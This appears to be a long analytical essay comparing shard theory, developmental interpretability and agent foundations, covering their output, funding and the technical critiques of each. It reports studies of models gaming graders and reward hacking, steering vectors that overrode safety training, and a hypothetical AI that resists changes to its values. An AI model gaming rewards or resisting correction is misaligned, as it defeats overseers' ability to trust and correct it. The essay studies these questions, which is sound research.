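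A researcher who had worked on the contrastive study objected that this view fits the growing evidence poorly and that models often game their tasks in everyday coding too. The essayist replied that they already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. By then the two disagreed mainly about how often models do this outside training and tests.

In the forum discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader quoted Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal representations of being graded that were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments, which suggests that reward seeking may depend on context. Steering the model away from these representations lowered its reward in training, so they affected behaviour. But the effects were mostly superficial changes in style and presentation,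 and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

A drive to please graders that is strong in some settings and weak in others fits the definition of a shard. In 2025, Turner took reward optimization more seriously partly because reinforcement can strengthen reward-seeking shards in a model that already knows what reward is. But nobody used shard theory to predict in which settings the drive would be strong, so the drive's dependence on context is only weak evidence for shards.

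In November 2026 Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because doing so increases their score. This would extend the evidence from unreleased checkpoints to a finished model, and it counts against explaining all such behaviour as habit. But a task score is not the training reward signal, so a model that pursues scores fits the description of wanting to "solve the task" better than it fits Turner's forecast.

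## Publications, people and funding since 2022

The 2026 experiments on reward seeking came from researchers at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Turner, whose essay had started the argument, gave up theoretical work on shard theory at the end of 2022. Meanwhile, developmental interpretability grew from four people with one small grant into part of an organisation with up to $160 million. Much of this difference has to do with who worked on each theory, who paid them and what the funders wanted, so it is not a reliable measure of the theories' merits.

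### Shard theory's output by year

LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, lets users tag posts by subject. Its tag page *Shard Theory* listed 54 posts in early 2026. One is a 2007 essay on evolution, which somebody tagged long after it appeared. Most of the others date from the theory's first two years:

| Year | Posts | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | Founding essays and the first criticisms |
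| 2023 | 20 | More criticism and restatement, the maze project, steering vectors |
| 2024 | 6 | Gradient routing, a comparison with human psychology, further criticism |
| 2025 | 3 | Two essays by other writers and a call for mentoring applicants |

The decline was more sudden than it looks in the yearly totals. The first of these 53 posts appeared on 7 July 2022, and 43 were out by mid-June 2023. The other ten appeared over the next two and a half years.

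The tag is a rough measure of activity because two of the twelve founding essays lack it, many posts by critics have it, and a two-minute note counts as much as a 50-minute report. Only two of the entries link directly to an academic paper. Readers gave their highest score, 441 points, to the 2023 post on steering GPT-2, whose method anyone can use without accepting shard theory. "Reward is not the optimization target" came second with 385.

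The theory also depended on very few people. Turner was the sole author of eight of the 24 posts from 2022. Team Shard was then a loose group of researchers in Berkeley, nominally part of a MATS stream led by John Wentworth. No institution was committed to continuing the work if Turner lost interest.

### Why Turner stopped

Turner has explained his decision more than once. He wrote that he had more to say about shard theory but got stuck and burned out while still explaining the basics. Some readers told him that everyone already knew these ideas, or that they had thought of them first, but he did not think those readers understood them. He felt many of his intuitions were not getting across. More theory also seemed less important to him without experimental evidence that real networks develop several goals, each active in its own situations. He later thought the maze project had supplied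 some. He learned from LessWrong's review of posts from 2022 that more people had appreciated the essays than he had realised.

In October 2024, Turner wrote on his site, TurnTrout, that he and Pope had underestimated the work needed to explain their first ideas, and so never got far into the more interesting parts. He wished he had set out his claims as separate propositions, which would have been easier to criticise, as Lawrence Chan had tried to do for him with the nine theses. He had turned to experiments because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference, and because he was tired of arguing online. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something other people could not do, wait for them to ask how, and only then tell them about the theory.

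Turner says the steering method inspired dozens of papers in 2023 and 2024. Researchers could use the method without adopting shard theory, and the shard theory tag gained only seven posts between mid-June 2023 and the end of 2024.

In 2023 Turner said that he put little value on further theoretical research, even in shard theory, which he rated well above other theory. A critic replied that experimental work makes sense only if its general direction is right, and that shard theorists had not answered basic objections. The critic also warned that a change of architecture can make experiments obsolete, as when a new design for image generators probably wasted much of the work on controlling the old one. That has not happened to steering, which worked in language models as well as in the small maze network where it was first tried. The complaint about unanswered objections still holds, since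 nobody has yet specified how shards bid or how their bids combine.

The shift towards language models may also have lost shard theory its audience, even if its claims about agents were true. Turner thought the theory suited agents better than chatbots, and found it harder to say what the shards in Google's Gemini might be than to reason about those of a person or a maze network. In 2023 and 2024 many alignment researchers were studying chatbots.

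### Team Shard's projects and the founders' later work

Turner kept mentoring, and his MATS profile lists the projects by cohort. The project after the maze work was on steering Llama 2. The next group searched for steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance, by looking for small changes in an early layer that had the largest effects on later layers. Some of the vectors they found overrode a model's safety training. In 2024 another group developed gradient routing, which limits which parameters particular training examples can update. Developers can then choose roughly where in a network a skill forms, and delete that region to remove the skill. A later project made unlearning harder to reverse by training a second model to imitate the one that had undergone it.

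Gradient routing has the clearest connection with shards, because in one application the group trained an agent so that separate regions of its network controlled different behaviours. But the group imposed that separation, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces separate parts by itself, which shard theory requires.

In *Team Shard*, the MATS description of their current stream, Turner and Alex Cloud of Anthropic credit shard theory with helping to produce steering vectors and other experimental insights. They also invite students to make the theory more mathematically rigorous, so Turner has become more willing to support theoretical work than he was in 2023. The formal definition that Chan asked for in December 2022 is still a project open to new students.

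Turner's own research has moved further from shards. In 2023 he joined Google DeepMind, where he and a colleague tried and failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores by steering. From November 2024 to September 2025 he worked on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond as if the prompt lacked certain cues, such as signs of the user's opinion or text added to get round the model's safety training. He left on 9 June 2026 in protest at Google's contract with the Pentagon, as he explained in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He is now an independent researcher, and MATS lists his current subject as training invariants into model behaviour, which fits consistency training.

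Optimism may have reduced the founders' interest in new theory. Turner told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that in late 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe at 80–85% if people developed human-level AI. Pope's documents led him to rethink how hard alignment was, and he now thinks technical alignment has gone very well. Pope went further in a 2023 debate with Shapira, saying that alignment had probably been "basically solved" for a couple of years, by training models to imitate people and then on human feedback. In *The conscience of AI*, an Oregon State University profile of him, he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. Somebody with that view has little reason to spend years on a new theory of alignment. Neither founder had to decide that shard theory was false to stop working on it, and in 2024 Turner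 still called it broadly correct.

### Timaeus from 2023 to 2025

Timaeus, a developmental interpretability organisation, began in October 2023, within months of the field's founding essay. It had a team of four and an initial budget of $145,000, presumably nearly all from a $142,000 grant made through the funding platform Manifund. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was one of the people who led the grant, and he also became an adviser to Timaeus.

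By early 2025 Timaeus had eight staff, expected to have up to 12 soon, and had about $2.5 million for the year. That was roughly 17 times its first budget for twice as many people, though the first budget was for a short research sprint by a new group. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two Open Philanthropy grants in January 2025 totaling $1,557,000, or about three-fifths of the $2.5 million if Timaeus spent all the grant money that year. The stated reason for the grants was that research on how data and architecture determine generalization "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". That reason concerns the theory's possible uses and does not depend on the claim to have verified key predictions.

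Timaeus described five experimental papers in its review of 2024. Major machine learning conferences had accepted two of them for 2025: AISTATS took the paper on estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), and ICLR took the study of attention heads as a spotlight. The other three were still under review. They covered stages in two small transformers, networks that generalise first and memorise later, and transformers that sort lists. The paper on stages had already won a best-paper award at a 2024 workshop. Acceptance at these conferences is some evidence that the measurements are competent, but it does not settle whether singular learning theory (SLT) explains ordinary training.

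Timaeus also set out to attract people through conferences, retreats, hackathons, online seminars and a discussion server. Its founders thought AI safety had too few senior researchers and saw SLT as a bridge to mathematics and physics. Mathematicians who joined could draw on existing theorems, familiar kinds of open problems and the expertise of Daniel Murfet, whereas people who wanted to work on shard theory in 2023 had a set of essays and no agreed definition of a shard. This difference probably explains much of the gap in growth, and would have done so even if all of SLT's predictions about gradient descent had been wrong.

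### Sequent, Resolution and the $160 million grant

In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus joined members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to found a nonprofit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Four of the seven founders named at launch came from Timaeus, including Murfet, who had earlier left a tenured post in pure mathematics. The best-known of the others is Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, to whom the research directors report. The founders aimed to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

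In July Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Resolution said that $108 million was firm and that $52 million depended on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. Within a couple of months Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff, according to a recruitment notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

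| Date | Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Timaeus | 4 | $145,000 |
| Early 2025 | Timaeus | 8 | About $2.5 million for the year |
| Summer 2026 | Resolution | Nearly 30 | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional |

The last row is not the budget of developmental interpretability. Resolution plans to spread its bets over several kinds of research, and its founders wrote that all of them could fail. They listed five areas of interest:

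- scalable oversight, or supervising systems more capable than their supervisors
- learning theory
- heuristic arguments, which are attempts to explain a model's behaviour mathematically without a full proof
- game theory
- personas, or the patterns of character in a model's behaviour

SLT is one of three entries under learning theory. Resolution intended to start with only some of the five areas, and said the final choice would depend on which research directors joined. If it split the $108 million in firm funding equally among all five and gave SLT all of learning theory's share, SLT would get about $22 million. That would be almost nine times Timaeus's 2025 budget, although the grant may have to last several years.

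Resolution's founders argued for a large organisation mainly because of automation. They said that AI models can now do useful mathematics and run experiments, that proofs help to filter out bad automated research, and that this work requires a great deal of computing power and tight security. They also expected a surge in donations from the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither these reasons nor the conditional $52 million depends on whether networks learn in Bayesian phase transitions, since Resolution can earn that money by hiring well and needing more computers. The grant is therefore weaker evidence that SLT has passed its tests than that Coefficient Giving trusts these researchers and wants more theory in alignment.

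Timaeus's founders wrote that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory, including their own, had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier, though they had hopes for 2025.

### Agent foundations over the same years

Activity in agent foundations is harder to count, partly because MIRI stopped publishing much of its research. In 2023 Turner, a committed opponent of MIRI's views, complained that it had put out almost no technical work since about 2016 that helps to align AI, and that it had disclosed none of its research for five years. He was judging usefulness as well as volume, and evidently did not count work like *Embedded Agency*, which came out in 2018 and 2019. A tally of public papers would miss MIRI's unpublished research and therefore understate how much people worked on these problems.

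Agent foundations also remained a subject that funders might support. Resolution listed it under game theory, next to the design of rules for strategic agents, so the $160 million could pay for some of it too. The labels have also become an unreliable way to tell what a researcher believes. MATS lists agent foundations first among Turner's research areas, although he developed shard theory largely in opposition to arguments from that tradition.

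## Whether either programme replaces agent foundations

A new theory can deal with an old question by answering it, by dissolving it (showing that it rests on a mistaken assumption) or by leaving it alone. To take over the work of agent foundations, shard theory or developmental interpretability would have to answer or dissolve most of its questions. Neither has done so in the four areas into which Demski and Garrabrant divided embedded agency:

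| Area | Shard theory | Developmental interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Embedded world-models | Takes a learned model for granted | Has a partial result about prediction |
| Robust delegation | Dissolves part of it and leaves the rest to the AI | Offers some control over what a network learns |
| Subsystem alignment | Expects competing parts but doesn't explain how they combine | Hopes to catch a dangerous part as it forms |

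### Choosing actions and modelling the world

The agent in the five-and-ten puzzle goes wrong while reasoning about an action it will not take. A network trained by reward need not reason about such actions. If it sometimes takes five dollars and sometimes ten, the larger reward reinforces taking the ten more strongly, and in time the network nearly always takes the ten. Training avoids the problem in this way only for choices that resemble ones the network has already made many times, and a capable agent will also face new ones.

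A harder problem, raised by Demski and Garrabrant, is whether an agent that plays against an exact copy of itself should choose as if it controlled both. Suppose two copies of a network each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns nothing. Developers can let each copy's reward reinforce only its own move, or they can let it reinforce both moves, since the same parameters produced them. If the network currently cooperates half the time and only a copy's own move counts, its expected reward changes at a rate of −1.5 as the chance of cooperating rises, so the network learns to defect. If both moves count, the rate is +2, and it learns to cooperate. By choosing an update rule, the developers settle this question in decision theory, perhaps without noticing.

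Singular learning theory (SLT) does not help with the problem of agents that are part of their environment. Its extension to reinforcement learning ranks policies by regret, which assumes a fixed environment that determines each policy's expected reward. That assumption fits Alexei, the video game player in "Embedded Agency", better than it fits Emmy, who is part of her own world.

SLT helps more with world-models. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a fully accurate model of it, so the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers, and many guarantees about Bayesian learning fail. *From SLT to AIT* bounds a learner's prediction error relative to the best settings its network allows, even if none of those settings is exactly right. But the bound covers prediction, not action, and applies only to an ideal Bayesian learner.

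Shard theorists assume that an agent learns its world-model by prediction, and they still face the problem of what happens when that model changes. Turner, on his site TurnTrout, gives the example of an AI that believes it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm. If it valued being near diamonds, it is no longer clear what "near" means. Turner lists this as an open question.

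### Turner's diamond proposal

Shard theory applies most to robust delegation, the problem of building a successor that keeps the original goals. Turner's fullest attempt at this problem is a 2022 story on TurnTrout about an AI that comes to care about diamonds while it is still unintelligent and keeps caring about them as it becomes very capable. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much simpler.

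MIRI had posed a stricter problem, which was to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, even assuming unlimited computing power. Turner thought that a pure maximizer was an unnatural target. He wanted an AI that makes a great many diamonds and may care about other things too. The story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, since it is only about whether developers can instil a value they have chosen. It runs roughly as follows:

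1. Developers train a network to predict a large body of data with more diamonds in it than usual. They then teach it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. The network now has a concept of diamonds.
2. They reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. At this stage it knows nothing about its training, so it cannot fake its reactions.
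3. They set harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, which always end near a diamond. Many shards grow, but the diamond shard grows most because it is involved every time. They also reward the agent for preferring an even chance of five diamonds to a certain two.
4. The agent keeps learning to predict what it will observe, which increasingly depends on its own decisions. It therefore learns to model itself and its training, and starts to avoid changes that would make it care less about diamonds.
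5. The shards reach a compromise, which Turner calls a "values handshake". The result is a stable set of preferences in which diamonds count most, alongside power, reward, games and, weakly, human approval.

A small policy like the one that grabbed trash shows why the penalties in step 2 matter. The policy has one weight for "diamond" and one for "shiny", both starting at zero. After one rewarded approach to a diamond, both weights are 0.5. If the agent then approaches another kind of shiny stone and receives a reward of −1, the weight for "shiny" falls to about 0.12, while the weight for "diamond" stays at 0.5. The penalties work only for decoys that the developers think of.

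Turner also argued that the diamond concept would last because, once the diamond shard reliably earns the reward, little pressure remains to replace its concept with a stranger one that the network learns later. He thought researchers could test the early steps on existing systems. Language models can now define a diamond, so there is less reason to worry that the concept wouldn't form at all, but getting a system to act on that concept is a separate problem.

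A smart AI might also look for something that fools its own diamond concept. Turner answered with an analogy. Someone who values time with friends doesn't want to trick themselves into believing they are with friends, because they can foresee that they would only be daydreaming. Demski and Garrabrant take a similar idea from Daniel Dewey. An agent that wants a high output from a reward button will try to seize the button, but an agent that judges the predicted results of its plans by its current goals has no reason to, because seizing it looks bad by those goals. Turner's answer was therefore already available within agent foundations.

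Demski and Garrabrant point out that, even with Dewey's idea, an AI whose goal is to satisfy people might still give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. Turner's example avoids this problem because diamonds have no preferences to manipulate. He acknowledged that this was a real simplification and expected his account to be harder to give for human values.

Agent foundations also has a design for an agent that does not maximise, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-looking fraction f of a trusted set of actions. If the average error in judging actions across the trusted set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 0.01, picking from the top 10% limits the overestimate to 0.1, and picking from the top 1% limits it to 1. Shard theorists have no comparable bound for an agent with many values. But a quantilizer has no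 particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers, and nobody has said where the trusted set would come from.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of MIRI expected the training to produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. He argued that once developers add tasks that require thought, the rewards also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any concern for diamonds would be mixed with a liking for glitter, or for stones cut in a certain style.

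Turner replied that his curriculum already included tasks that require thought, and that other values could coexist with the one for diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and said this was one of the main ways the story could fail.

They disagreed more deeply about what happens when the agent reflects on its values. Soares observed that people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices the inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those nearby. People do not necessarily side with their stronger feeling. A person may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease on reflection. Soares saw no reason to expect that an AI with many shards would settle on valuing diamonds.

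Turner's reason was that an agent that decides mainly by whether a plan leads to more diamonds will reject a change to its values that leads to fewer. He thought Soares's example showed that a value can lose out when it conflicts directly with other powerful values, not that any value might vanish.

Turner's argument is sound if diamonds already dominate the agent's decisions when it starts to reflect, but that is much of what Soares doubted. The agent must also be able to tell which changes to itself are safe, which is the problem of robust delegation again. An agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, so it needs some other basis for trust. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways in which formal attempts to provide one fail. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that does so for no reason can put off a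 task forever, always expecting to do it later.

Turner's AI would have practical advantages over its developers, such as being able to inspect its own parameters, test changes on copies of itself and return to a backup if its values drifted. These might well be enough, but then the AI would have solved the problem of delegation, and Turner does not explain how.

Soares also doubted that success would teach researchers much, because MIRI had posed its problem to learn how to aim any mind at a chosen target. Turner compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which was good advice even though it does not tell anyone how to write good visual features by hand. The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers could test a vision system on images it had not seen, whereas the developers in Turner's story cannot check how an AI's values will survive reflection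 until the AI reflects.

### The charge of unexplained steps

*Shard theory alignment requires magic* makes a broader complaint, using "magic" to mean a step that people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do. One such step is choosing the training tasks. The agent never needs to think about human beings if the tasks are too simple, and it may learn habits that earn some reward but don't accomplish the task if they are too hard. For example, a beginner who plays chess only against a very strong program, and gets a reward for each piece captured, will learn to trade pieces rather than to win.

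Another difficulty is when an agent begins to protect its values. If it starts too early, it will lock in crude values, and if it starts too late, it will already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Developers who want to instil human values must also decide whose welfare to reward, and over what period.

Turner disliked the title and pointed out that he had raised many of these questions himself. He had also called for a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he doubted that there was a narrow range of good choices with failure on either side. He thought values might form so robustly that the obvious ways of training an AI would work, whether or not anyone knew this beforehand. The critic asked how anyone would learn that this was true. Another supporter of shard theory thought that almost any human-friendly values would be enough to prevent extinction, but agreed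 that reflection raised serious problems that nobody knew how to solve.

As Turner said, a plan can work without anyone knowing why. Developers still need some reason for confidence before they carry it out, and Turner accepted that this would take more information. Both sides liked the idea of studying how a sequence of tasks shapes the values of simple agents. Brown and Young later ran similar experiments in mazes, but their agents did not reflect on their own goals, so the results give no evidence about timing.

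### From many shards to one agent

AXRP introduced its interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless, coherent optimizer or a mixture of desires that depend on context. It could be a mixture first and an optimizer later, and critics have pressed shard theorists hardest on how that change would happen. Explaining how the parts come to form a single agent is the reverse of the subsystem alignment problem, in which Demski and Garrabrant start from a single agent and worry that its parts will work against it.

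Richard Ngo thought shard theorists should study subagents arranged in a hierarchy. Simple heuristics would combine into small subagents, which would combine into larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. A person's separate habits of caring about others, for instance, might combine into a general commitment to utilitarianism. Ngo noted that the idea was old and that Marvin Minsky had described intelligence similarly. The founding essay on shard theory instead estimated that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is. In Ngo's view, shard theorists were so determined to reject the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents arise from shards.

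Turner replied that he had once written about the question in some detail. He mentioned the diamond story as less closely related, but its "values handshake" describes how shards could become more coherent. In TurnTrout's account of the handshake, an agent wants to look at a nearby diamond, but doing so first would make it miss a chance to collect 100 more elsewhere. If it collects the distant diamonds first and looks at the nearby one afterwards, the looking and collecting shards both gain, so both should favour a change that makes the agent act this way.

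That covers only cases where everyone can gain. Suppose one shard wants diamonds, another wants staples, and the agent has 100 units of material that could become either. Once the agent is using all the material, giving one shard more means giving the other less. Avoiding waste does not determine whether the split is 90 to 10 or 50 to 50. Turner expected shards to trade, with the agent using each kind of comet for whatever it suits best, but trade does not settle the split either. Shard theorists would need a theory of bargaining, which is closer to agent foundations than to the study of training.

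The thesis on Chan's list that planning shards take control raises a related doubt. If they do, shard theory might describe only a stage that agents pass through. One critic had used the same prediction as an argument against shard theory, and was confused to find it among the theory's claims. Turner expects many kinds of shard-based mind to end up maximizing expected utility. He considers this a mild claim, because an agent would construct its utility function to serve values it already had.

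Even so, the claim makes the two traditions more compatible. If Turner is right, theories of ideal agents may describe the form that such minds eventually take, and shard theory would explain which goals they still have when they reach it.

Another commenter concluded that shard theory fits animals and present language models but is dangerously incomplete for more reflective systems. The commenter expected greater intelligence to turn future models into maximizers or make them aim at reward, and so thought most of the theory's lessons for alignment were wrong. This was more a forecast than a demonstration, though o3's behaviour partly fits it, since the late checkpoint followed its grader much more consistently than the early one did. But the late checkpoint differed in having more reinforcement learning, which is not the same as being more reflective.

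A participant in a separate debate argued that evidence about the insides of language models could never decide between shard theory and the classical view, and that only a formal theory of general intelligence or a close study of a generally intelligent AI could. That seems too strong. Models such as o3 already reason about how people grade them, so researchers can test whether a model's choices become more consistent as it reasons more about itself.

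Developmental interpretability would be very useful if it could show a hidden optimiser forming in a network. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions such an optimiser as one reason a model that did well in training might act unsafely. But the local learning coefficient (LLC) rises when a network becomes more complex for any reason, so researchers would have to recognise the optimiser among all the other structures. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that nobody could yet say, even in theory, what optimisation is for an agent inside its environment.

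### Kosoy's review of developmental interpretability

Vanessa Kosoy, the research lead at CORAL, has a mathematical theory of learning agents that belongs to the agent foundations tradition. In a review under the founding essay of developmental interpretability, she called the programme one of the most interesting in alignment. She liked that it tried to understand deep learning directly, used a powerful mathematical tool and combined theory with experiments. She also thought it might complement her own research.

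Kosoy had three reservations:

- The founders put phase transitions at the centre. She would have put generalization there, because alignment depends on a system's good behaviour carrying over to new situations. A sufficiently universal theory of generalization might even help to specify how an AI should infer human values.
- SLT describes only ideal Bayesian learning. Kosoy suggested extending it to gradient descent or to another practical method, perhaps with a geometric quantity that determines how long learning takes.
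- SLT does not explain what is special about neural networks. She wondered, for example, whether some general principle explains why transformers work about as well as anything could.

Kosoy thought SLT would become the theory of deep learning, and perhaps of learning in general, if someone filled the last two gaps. Later work has only partly closed the gap between SLT and gradient descent. Her point about neural networks resembles the part of Skalse's criticism that remains unanswered.

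The founders had anticipated some of Kosoy's concern about phase transitions. In *Announcing Timaeus*, they wrote that the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody could yet say how common these transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment. The programme has since moved towards the emphasis she prefers, studying how the choice of training data affects generalization. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, kave and Garrett discuss a still more ambitious plan to solve the problem of learning human values by building on SLT.

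The founders of Resolution, several of whom came from Timaeus, made a more modest claim in 2026. They wrote that SLT might show when to intervene in training ("the knobs") but not what the model should do (the settings), for which they looked mainly to scalable oversight. They do not expect SLT by itself to answer the questions about values that belong to robust delegation.

### Succession, complementarity or neither

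The case for replacing agent foundations is that researchers produced capable AI by training it, not by deriving it from a theory of rational choice. Turner argued that assuming unlimited computing power leads people to imagine an agent that searches every possible plan for the one with the highest score, a design he thought almost impossible to align. If no one is going to build such an agent, some problems about controlling it may never arise. This is a good reason to doubt that every problem in agent foundations matters in practice, but the questions about copies, successors and bargaining between values still arise for trained agents.

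The view that these programmes complement agent foundations has better support. Resolution's founders, who list agent foundations among their interests, expect some of its ideas to be useful in training language models. Their example is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Game theory might show that honest argument is the best strategy for both debaters, but that doesn't help if gradient descent never leads them to it. Learning theory could show which strategies training can reach. A commenter on embedded agency similarly argued that a system built like an agent is unlikely to exist unless some learning process produced it. If so, a theory of agents that ignores how they form would miss something important.

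The two new programmes might also neither help agent foundations nor replace it. In *kh's Shortform*, a set of notes on how neural networks learn, kh remarks that learning theory looks hard to make relevant to alignment. Timaeus accepted early on that people should judge its basic science by what it contributes to alignment. So far it has contributed some control over small networks and one reward model. Developers might keep aligning their models by trial and error, without either programme or agent foundations.

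Automation could change how the three compare. After DeepMind's AlphaProof proved mathematical theorems, Kosoy wrote that good AI proof assistants would greatly speed up agent foundations and might determine whether it succeeds. Resolution is also betting on AI mathematics, citing the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But its founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Agent foundations still has no definition of optimization for an embedded agent, and shard theory has no definition of a shard, so faster proofs alone would not be enough for either.
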